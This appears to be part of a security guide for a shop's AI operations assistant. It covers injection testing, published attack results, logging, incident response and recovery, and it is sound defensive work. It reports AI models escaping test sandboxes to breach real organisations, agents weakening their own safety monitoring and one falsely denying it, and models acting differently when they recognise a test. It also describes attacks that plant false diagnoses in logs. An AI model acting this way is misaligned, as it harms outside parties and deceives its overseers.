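Injection tests are designed to make the assistant do harm, so testers need a copy of production with invented customers and fake credentials. The copy should use the same model, instructions, tools, filters and gates as the real deployment. It should have no connection to production or the internet, apart from a controlled route to the model's provider if the model runs elsewhere.

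Even tests run by experts have affected people and organisations outside the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in these tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes models that reached the internet from test environments and broke into three organisations' systems.

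Those models were working on hacking tasks, so an assistant asked to diagnose a slow checkout is less likely to behave this way. Closing the network isn't complete protection. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Fake credentials limit the damage if a model escapes.

Pasquini and colleagues have released AIOpsDoom as open-source software, so the shop can run the attack against its own copy of the system. The shop should add messages claiming that nothing is wrong, and messages split across several log entries. It should also include a real fault in some runs, which the original AIOpsDoom tests did not do.

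The engineers also need to test the assistant without hostile text, because some models in the LogJack study ran dangerous commands after reading harmless logs. If the shop's assistant proposes a harmful change in 5% of clean runs and 8% of attacked runs, the attack accounts for only about three percentage points. An injection filter won't fix the other five, since those failures occur even without an injection.

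### Planted faults with the defences on and off

To find out whether hiding visitors' text harms diagnosis, the engineers plant the same faults once with the defences on and once with them off, and compare how often the assistant finds the cause. SREGym's faults are a reasonable starting set, but the shop should add some that depend on what a visitor types.

Small tests can easily miss a loss of accuracy. In AIOpsShield's benchmark, the assistant succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the defense and 18 of 36 without it. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends from a loss of about 26 percentage points to a gain of about 20. A test would need roughly 350 runs in each condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 60%.

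Few small companies will run that many cases. They can learn more by reading the cases where the assistant found the cause without the defences but missed it with them. If a template removed a detail the assistant needed, an engineer can fix the template and run the case again.

### What to count

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions attempted | Runs in which the model requested a harmful operation |
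| Harmful actions completed | Runs in which the target system actually changed |
| Useful work kept | Share of planted faults diagnosed and repaired, with and without the defences |
| False alarms | Harmless records or legitimate actions that a defence blocked |

Testers need to count attempted and completed actions separately because the two counts measure different parts of the deployment. Suppose the shop runs 200 injection tests on two versions of its assistant. The version with narrow permissions attempts 40 harmful actions and completes none. The version with broad permissions attempts four and completes all four.

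Tests should count both the harmful actions an assistant attempts and those it completes. The version with narrow permissions completed none, but planted text misled it into attempting them in a fifth of its runs, and those attempts may start to succeed if someone later widens its permissions. The version with broad permissions looks ten times safer if only attempts are counted, although it is the only one that did any damage. For an assistant that can only advise, a harmful recommendation should count as an attempt.

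The engineers should check the target system's state to judge whether an attack succeeded, because the assistant's final answer may show no sign of it. In one benchmark that Shah and Kathrotia cite, assistants often took an unauthorised action while producing correct work, so a test that checked only the finished work would have passed them.

An assistant can also avoid harm by doing nothing. The security company Reco found that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned nearly identical safety scores in its tests, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. An engineer who gets an empty response during an outage gets neither help nor a warning that the assistant was attacked. The shop should therefore measure how much useful work the assistant does in the attacked runs as well.

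Because hostile records are rare, most alarms can be false even when a filter seldom flags harmless records. Suppose a filter catches 94.5% of hostile log lines and wrongly flags one harmless line in 1,000, the rates that Koutidis and colleagues measured for their proxy. If the assistant reads 50,000 lines a day and five are hostile, the filter will raise about 55 alarms a day. Only about five will be real, and engineers may soon stop reading the alarms.

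Bilal and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole workflow, which means also measuring recovery, cost and how often a person had to step in. These don't measure security directly, but an assistant that needs human help in every second incident saves little time, however safe it is.

### What a perfect score still allows

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* failures and no successes, the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

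*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

An assistant that resists 180 independent attacks, the number of trials in AIOpsDoom's main experiment, could therefore still have a true failure rate of about 1.7%. An attacker can make many more than 180 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *m* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ, which is about 63% when *p* is 1% and *m* is 100.

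| True success rate per attempt | Clean trials needed to rule out a higher rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99% |
| 1% | 299 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10% |

The tests in the last row would take about 250 hours at five minutes a run, and an attacker who could write 100 log lines would still have a one-in-ten chance of success. Testing alone can't show that an assistant is safe to leave unattended with a dangerous permission, so the operator has to remove that permission.

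### When attempts are not independent

Repeating one attack adds less information than trying a new one. AIOpsDoom's 180 trials were 36 different set-ups run five times each. If the five runs of a set-up always had the same result, 180 trials without a failure would provide only as much information as 36, and the highest plausible failure rate would rise from 1.7% to 8%.

Successful attacks can be concentrated in a few scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a browser test in which attackers made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. They succeeded 29 times, all within ten scenarios. Independent attempts at the same average rate would have produced successes in about 26 scenarios. With the product's auto mode on, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. That puts the true success rate below about 0.3% if the attempts were independent, but only below 2.7% if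 all ten attempts in a scenario always had the same outcome.

A persistent attacker can succeed less often than the formula predicts when successes cluster in certain scenarios. VentureBeat reports that attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt when the model was operating a graphical interface. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 98% by the twentieth attempt. The reported rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, presumably because nearly all attempts failed in some scenarios.

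Differences in success rates between messages can also help the attacker. Suppose one of 100 messages always works and the rest never do, so the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one message at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, but one who sends each message once is certain to succeed. An attacker who learns from each refusal can find the working message sooner. The shop should therefore use most of its test runs to try different attacks, and report how many distinct attacks succeeded as well as how many attempts did.

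### Published results for models of late 2026

System cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's tests, now include detailed injection results. The results for Fable 5.1, from September 2026, come largely from Gray Swan, a security testing firm. One test uses a fixed set of 1,804 attacks that people had written for public competitions. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most were between 24 and 53%.

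Gray Swan also trained an attacking program against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then ran it against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later built a stronger version with longer training and more varied attacks. The table gives the results with the models' extended reasoning on. The "probes" are a filter that inspects tool results before the model acts on them.

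| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, up to 15 attempts | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| First trained attacker, per attempt | 9.26% | 2.68% |
| Stronger trained attacker, per attempt | 56.87% | 90.93% |
| Stronger attacker with probes on, per attempt | 12.80% | 18.21% |
| Scenarios it beat at least once with probes on | 36 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

On the fixed set's coding tasks alone, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.3% after 15 attempts, compared with 56.87% for a single attempt by the stronger trained attacker. The probes cut that attacker's success rate per attempt by more than three-quarters, but it still succeeded in 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without them. A filter that greatly reduces the success rate per attempt may therefore do little against an attacker who can keep trying.

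Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it later attacked. An outsider can't practise on the shop's own logs, but they can buy the same assistant and practise on a copy they have built.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which Anthropic cites, tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each one. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

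Headlines can therefore go out of date quickly. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 was nearly immune to injection in Anthropic's own software. Attacks succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, and the success rate on Gray Swan's fixed set was 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September, after Anthropic had added new attacks and scenarios to its reported results, the Gray Swan figure was 4.8%. The stronger coding attacker beat Opus 5 in nine attempts out of ten. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, which is less reassuring given Opus 5's weaknesses.

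OpenAI's figures show that its models resist direct attacks, which are typed into the conversation, better than indirect ones, which arrive in outside content. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. Attacks on an operations assistant are mostly indirect, so the lower figure is the relevant one. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

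PromptArmor, the firm behind the Antigravity demonstration, tests longer business tasks and uses ordinary software to check whether each attack worked. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits from finding weaknesses, just as model developers benefit from reporting few.

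### How far these results carry over to operations

None of these figures measures resistance to a false diagnosis in a log. AIOpsDoom's false diagnoses succeeded where ordinary injection phrasings failed, so a model that resists a planted instruction to send out files may still accept an invented explanation for a server error. The highest published attack success rates, however, come from attackers who knew far more about the target than a stranger would.

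Repeated attempts are also harder to notice in operations. Anthropic points out that a real attacker who keeps trying is more likely to get caught, but planting text in a website's logs produces failed requests, and a busy site already receives thousands of those a day.

The model that answers may not be the one the shop chose. When Anthropic's cybersecurity filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 can answer instead. This happened for about 64% of requests in the stronger coding test. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An operations assistant that reads records of attempted break-ins might well trigger the same filter, so the shop should find out which model answers and test that one too.

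Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) highlights Anthropic's finding that this recognition shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. The audits examined general behaviour rather than resistance to injection, and cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report whether the effect made the model look safer. The shop can reduce the problem by using realistic names and traffic in its test copy instead of servers called "test-1".

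OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. Published results are useful for ruling out weak models and choosing which to test first, but they can't justify giving an assistant a permission that the shop's own tests haven't covered.

### Testing after release

| Change | Tests to repeat |
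|---|---|
| New model, or a new version of it | All injection tests and planted faults |
| New tool or wider permission | Permission tests, and injection tests aimed at the new action |
| New data source, or new people who can write to one | Marker strings, and injection tests through that source |
| New filter or standing instructions | Planted faults and injection tests |
| New approval rule or rate limit | Permission tests |

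A provider may change its model without any action by the customer, so the shop should record which model version each investigation used and run the tests again when the version changes. For an assistant that can change production, repeating all the tests every three months would fit the schedule for reviewing the access map.

One test should last as long as a real outage, because many programs that run assistants replace the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. An engineer could tell the assistant at the start not to touch the payment service, give it several hours of work, and then introduce a fault that restarting the service would seem to fix.

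The shop can also run a harmless attack in production. Each week, a script plants a false diagnosis whose remedy is to restart a service that has no users. If the assistant requests the restart, the shop records an attempted harmful action without putting customers at risk. The on-call engineer should know about the test so that nobody investigates it as a real incident.

It is also useful to count the gates' refusals. A sudden rise may mean that someone is attacking the assistant or that a new model behaves worse. A week with no refusals could mean that the assistant behaved well or that a gate has stopped recording. The nightly permission tests will distinguish the two, because they should always produce some refusals.

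### What an auditor should ask for

A summary such as "passed injection testing" tells an auditor very little. The auditor should ask for:

- the exact model version, instructions, tools, permissions and filter settings in each test;
- the number of distinct attacks, attempts and completed actions, including any runs the company excluded and why;
- the target systems' own logs of refused operations;
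- each failure, what the company changed afterwards, and the result of the repeat test;
- a list matching every written safety rule to the control that enforces it.

The last item often exposes the largest gap. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, 84 to 96% of the security rules in assistants' instruction files had no matching control in the surrounding program.

The auditor should also pick a few real production changes at random and ask the company to reconstruct them. The records should show when each change happened, whose authority the assistant used, which approval covered it, what text the model had read, and which checks the change passed. Many companies may struggle with this. Researchers who replayed existing assistant logs through a monitoring program found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

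The surrounding program should write these records, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Shah and Kathrotia built a program that records each movement of text between the model's input, its memory and outside systems. In 240 test runs with planted failures, that program's records helped locate causes and revealed violations that were not visible in logs of tool calls alone.

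### Official advice and legal duties

Most government publications on securing assistants are advice. For a business like the shop, that advice includes David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, NIST's concept paper on agent identity, and the token guidelines that NIST produced with the US cybersecurity agency CISA. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with Gray Swan on its fixed set of attacks, but a good score against those attacks does not mean that a government has certified the assistant.

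The shop's binding duties are more likely to come from general rules that apply whether or not it uses AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that handle personal data to have, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing their security measures. If an assistant can read customers' records, they have to protect it too. The payment card industry's security standard, which applies through contracts, requires many businesses to run penetration tests every year and after significant changes.

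Advice can also become binding by contract. If a large customer's contract requires the shop to follow NIST's token guidelines, the shop has to follow them even though no law requires it. The shop's auditor should therefore label each requirement as law, contract or advice, and name the document it comes from.

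## Recording, stopping and undoing what the assistant does

Testing can make a harmful change less likely but can't rule one out. When one happens, the online shop has to find out what the assistant did, stop it and repair the damage, and it can't do that unless it was already keeping records.

### What a useful record contains

Suppose the assistant rolled back the checkout service at 02:14. The record should let an engineer answer six questions.

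| What to record | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| What started the task | Alert 4127, slow checkout | Was it a person, an alert or another assistant? |
| Sources read | Three log queries, marked as containing visitors' text | Could an outsider have influenced the decision? |
| Tool calls and arguments | Roll back checkout from version 5.2 to 5.1 | What exactly did the model request? |
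| Identity used | The assistant's own identity, with the token's number, scope and expiry | Whose permissions allowed it? |
| Gate decisions | No database change: passed. Approved by Maria, used once | Which checks let it through? |
| Resulting change | The deployment system's own entry, showing 5.1 live at 02:15 | Did it really happen? |

The program surrounding the assistant should record the time and the exact model version. It should also count how often each approval is used because, as Shah and Kathrotia point out, an assistant that retries a step or resumes after a crash can carry out one approved action several times.

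A log of tool calls alone is much less useful than a full record. Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 runs and tried to trace each one to the step where it began. Tool-call logs led to the right step in 16.7% of runs, and full records in 98.3%. When they removed the links showing which text fed into which later step, full records led to the right step in only 48.3%. They chose both the faults and the fields to record, so the gap may be smaller in practice. Still, a tool-call log can show that the assistant rolled back checkout, but not that it had just read a log line written by a stranger that recommended the rollback.

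### Why the model's own account is not evidence

The assistant's own explanation of why it rolled back checkout is weak evidence, like the PocketOS assistant's "confession". The model can't look up the calculation that led to the rollback, and any planted text that distorted the action can also distort the explanation if it is still in the input. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied having done so.

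According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a model can respond differently to the same input, so investigators need the original output and can't rely on running the task again to reproduce it.

Google requires its assistants to log their reasoning. This can give an engineer leads, such as the log line that an assistant relied on, which the engineer should then look up. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with allied agencies, similarly recommends checking agents' reports against system logs.

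### Keeping records where the assistant can't alter them

The surrounding program should send its records to a separate cloud account, where it can add entries but can't change or delete them. The Directorate recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and that any request to delete logs wait for a person's approval. An operations assistant's job may include clearing old logs from a full disk, so the shop should keep audit records apart from the ordinary logs that the assistant manages.

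Hash chaining makes tampering visible. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing the data changes the fingerprint. Each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(record *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

If someone edits record 50, its hash no longer matches the one that record 51 used. An intruder who controls the whole store could recompute all the later hashes or delete records from the end. The shop can expose either change by copying the latest hash to an unrelated system every few minutes.

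The chain can't reveal an action that never reached the log, such as a request a thief makes with a copied token. Only the target system's own log would show it, so the shop needs to keep that log too.

### Logging long runs without storing secrets

If the model's input averages 400 kilobytes and an investigation takes 1,000 steps, saving every input in full would use 400 megabytes, most of it repeated text. Saving each piece of text once and referring to it afterwards by its identifier and hash takes much less space. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, so 1,000 would take about half a megabyte, plus the saved text. Most types of record took less than 25 microseconds to write. Screenshots are the main exception. A thousand can take up anything from hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes, and the program can't fetch an old screen again.

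The shop might keep the full text for 30 days and the short records for a year. After 30 days, an engineer with a copy of a hostile message could still use the hashes to check whether the assistant had read it, but couldn't find a hostile message they had no copy of, because a hash can't be turned back into text. If the assistant copied text into its long-term notes, the shop should keep the original for as long as the notes exist.

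The log should contain a token's ID number but never the token itself, and software should scan each entry for secrets before saving it. Ordinary hashes don't hide short values such as phone numbers, because someone could hash every possible number and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret key. The full text should be encrypted and only a few people should be able to read it, since it contains the same kind of material that outsiders could watch in Azure SRE Agent's exposed activity stream.

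### Signals of trouble

Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026) is a fictional exercise in which a booking company's support assistant changes hotel reservations overnight. The assistant's own log lists 214 changes across 19 customers' accounts, all under one ticket from a twentieth customer. The team first suspects the ticket's wording, then a model update.

An hour later, someone reads the target system's access log. It shows that every customer's guest records were exported with the assistant's credential, from an address outside the assistant's network, almost 90 minutes before the ticket existed. The company's first warning was an email from a hotel, seven hours after the export.

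Comparing the target system's log with the assistant's own records would have caught this early. Every use of the assistant's credential in the log should match an entry in those records. If one doesn't, either a record is missing or someone else is using the credential.

| Signal | Possible rule | Innocent explanation | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential used outside the task | No matching record, or an unfamiliar network address | A record that arrived late | Disable the credential |
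| Far more queries than usual | Ten times the customer records read in a typical outage | An unusually large outage | Pause and ask a person |
| Attempt at a forbidden action | A request for a new role or a stored key | Unclear instructions | Switch to read-only |
| Change to alerting | A muted alert, a higher threshold or shorter log retention | Planned maintenance | Hold the change for approval |

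The volume rule should count customer records separately from log lines, because any serious outage produces a burst of log queries. A rule that one ticket may affect only one customer would have stopped the fictional assistant at its first change to another customer's booking.

Poor records also cause false alarms. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, general monitoring rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because the logs lacked approvals and timestamps.

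An attacker could trigger an automatic response on purpose to disable the assistant during an outage, as with filters that refuse whole requests. Switching the assistant to read-only does less harm than shutting it down, since it can still help with diagnosis. Alarms should reach staff through a channel the assistant can't mute.

### The first hour of a suspected hijack

At 02:20, an alarm reports that the assistant's credential is being used to export customers' addresses during an investigation of slow checkout. The on-call engineer doesn't know whether the cause is planted text, a stolen credential or a bug, but should take the same first steps in each case. The times below are targets for a small team to practise against.

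| Minutes | Step | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Stop new actions | Notes the time, sets the gates to refuse all the assistant's changes, and stops the credential broker |
| 2–5 | Revoke credentials | Disables them at each target system, starting with any that can export or delete data |
| 5–10 | Stop running jobs | Cancels exports, rollouts and scheduled tasks, then checks that the revoked credentials no longer work |
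| 10–20 | Preserve records | Copies the model's input, the assistant's notes, its disk and the target systems' logs to a separate account |
| 20–35 | Find what else read the text | Searches other sessions, other assistants, tickets and staff chat |
| 35–60 | Reverse changes | Lists the changes from the target systems' logs and starts with the most harmful |
| By 60 | Tell those affected | Sends customers the known facts and what they should do |

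A second person should keep the timeline and handle messages so that the engineer can concentrate on the systems. Customers facing immediate harm should hear about the problem sooner than the table suggests. In the exercise, two hotels have guests arriving that day with altered bookings, and the hotels need a warning long before anyone knows the cause.

The engineer starts with the gates and credentials because closing the chat window leaves any stolen token working. AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026) puts this as "Cut the hands, not the brain." Google's engineers have an emergency "Red Button" (Papapanagiotou and colleagues) that can pause all of its assistants' current actions, block new ones, or withdraw permission to act alone everywhere. It works because Google's assistants make their changes through one control service. If the shop's assistant connects directly to five systems,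 the engineer has to block it in all five.

**Jobs that continue.** Stopping the model doesn't stop work that another system has already accepted. If the assistant asked the deployment system to replace ten copies of checkout, that system will still replace all ten. Exports and scheduled tasks also continue. The assistant may also have created accounts or started other assistants, and the Directorate warns that operators can't always see those assistants. The engineer should search each target system's log for everything the assistant's identity started or created.

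Some jobs are dangerous to interrupt. A half-finished change to a database's structure may leave checkout unable to use either the old layout or the new one. The shop should decide in advance which jobs to cancel, which to pause and which to let finish.

Official and industry advice differs on whether to save evidence before containing an incident. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man puts stopping ongoing harm first, and Reco advises delaying revocation only if the delay is deliberate and has a time limit. While addresses are leaving the company, the engineer should stop the export first. Little evidence will be lost if the shop has been sending its activity records to another location all along.

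It also helps to disable credentials instead of deleting them. In the exercise, the team finds a second credential with the same name as the assistant's, created eleven days earlier from a former contractor's account. Deleting it might erase the record of who made it.

A planted log line may also have reached the security team's assistant or an earlier session. Searching by hash finds only exact copies, and an attacker can vary the wording, so the team should also search for other records from the same source and time. It should quarantine those records and clear any notes the assistant made from them. The Coalition warns that attackers can target AI forensic tools too, so any model that helps with this search should run in an isolated environment without the ability to change anything.

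An early message about an incident should give the known facts, any steps customers need to take and the time of the next message, without guessing at the cause. The fictional team makes this mistake when it starts drafting a note that blames the model provider's update before it has seen the access log. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company normally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. All 50 US states also have their own breach laws, so the shop should call a lawyer as soon as it suspects that data has left its systems.

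### How quickly revocation takes effect

A deleted credential can keep working for several minutes. In tests by the company Aikido Security, some of Google's servers rejected a deleted API key within seconds, while others accepted it for up to 23 minutes (Leon 2026, *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*). The median across ten trials was about 16 minutes (Help Net Security, *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*). Google reopened the report as a top-priority bug on 22 May 2026, so deletion may take effect faster now. CyberInsider lists the results for other Google credentials.

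| Credential | When it stops working | What else to do |
|---|---|---|
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds after deletion | Check for tokens already issued with it |
| Newer Gemini API key | About a minute after deletion | Watch for further requests |
| Older Google API key | Up to 23 minutes after deletion, in the May 2026 tests | Switch off the service it reaches, if the shop can do without it |
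| Signed token that the target checks by itself | At its expiry time | Block the assistant's identity at the target |
| Open database connection | Often only when someone closes it | Close it by hand after changing the password |

A signed token can keep working after it is revoked because the target system checks its signature and expiry time but doesn't check with the identity provider that it is still valid. A short lifetime limits how long this can last. In the median trial, a deleted Google key kept working for more than 15 minutes, so a token with a 15-minute lifetime would have expired sooner.

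The shop should measure these times for its own credentials. An engineer can create a harmless test credential of each type, revoke it, and keep sending requests until the target has refused every request for several minutes. One refusal isn't enough, because another server may still accept the credential.

### Reversing the changes

The team should list the changes from the target systems' logs, because a thief's changes would be missing from the assistant's records. Returning everything to last night's version is rarely the best repair. Papapanagiotou and colleagues prefer to switch off the faulty feature or write a targeted fix, because when dozens of code changes have followed a bad one, rolling back to the last good version can also remove bug fixes and security patches.

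Restoring data needs similar care. If the shop handles 600 checkouts an hour and restores its whole database from a six-hour-old copy, it could lose 3,600 genuine orders. When the assistant has altered 200 records, engineers should restore the copy beside the live database and use it to correct only those records.

After a hijack, the shop should also open a new session instead of rewinding the old one, and repeat its injection tests before it restores write access. Servers that run models often keep partly processed text to save time, and some keep it after a session is rewound. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on models with downloadable weights in which this leftover material changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the discarded text. Rebuilding the stored material fixed every case.

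### Backups and restore tests

Backups protect the shop only if the assistant, or someone with its credentials, can't delete them too. PocketOS's backups were deleted this way. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* (2026) calls for backups that are recent, tested, and protected from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. For the shop, this means keeping backups in a separate cloud account with its own administrators and login. The backup program can add copies there but can't remove them, and the assistant has no access at all, because the copies contain every customer's data.

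Delayed deletion gives engineers time to notice that a database is missing, but it doesn't protect against wrong values in a database that is still running. Each new backup copies those values. If the shop keeps seven daily copies and discovers the damage after ten days, all seven will contain it. Adding a weekly copy that is kept for three months would preserve clean data for longer, but it would require more storage and delay the complete removal of customers' deleted data.

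A message that a backup succeeded usually shows only that a program wrote a file. Once a month, an engineer should restore the latest copy to an isolated environment, compare the number of orders with the live system, and place a test order. The engineer should also record how long the restore took and how much recent data was missing. Once or twice a year, the engineer should run the test without access to the main cloud account, because the team may otherwise discover during an emergency that the key for decrypting its backups was stored there.

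Some actions can't be undone. Nobody can recall customers' addresses once a stranger has copied them, and an email that the assistant sent to 5,000 people stays in their inboxes. The shop can replace a leaked password, warn customers about likely fraud and ask recipients to delete a file, but it can't confirm that every copy is gone. A gate before these actions is therefore far more useful than any recovery plan.

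### Working without the assistant

A hijack forces the organization to switch off its assistant during an incident, and an outage at the model's provider can make the assistant unavailable without warning. Engineers then have to diagnose and repair faults themselves.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that artificially preserving manual skills that can't scale is counterproductive, and that engineers should move on to designing safeguards and judging assistants' work. That may be reasonable for routine repairs at Google's size. The shop has far fewer systems and probably hasn't tested a second assistant, so it still needs people who can keep checkout running.

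The team can keep a short list of skills that engineers must practise without the assistant: reading the main dashboards, restarting a service, rolling back a release, moving traffic and restoring a backup. If the assistant shortens two-hour outages by 52%, practising on 12 real outages a year would add about 12 hours of downtime. A monthly exercise with planted faults in the test copy adds no downtime and takes perhaps two hours of each engineer's time.

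The tools must work without the assistant. Alerts should go straight to the on-call engineer if the assistant hasn't responded within two minutes. Engineers need a copy of the runbooks that they can open when the main cloud account is down, and an emergency login that doesn't depend on the assistant's broker. The assistant should also post its findings to the ticket as it works, because it can't hand over an investigation after its provider has failed. If engineers suspect a hijack, they should treat those findings as unverified and start again from the original telemetry.
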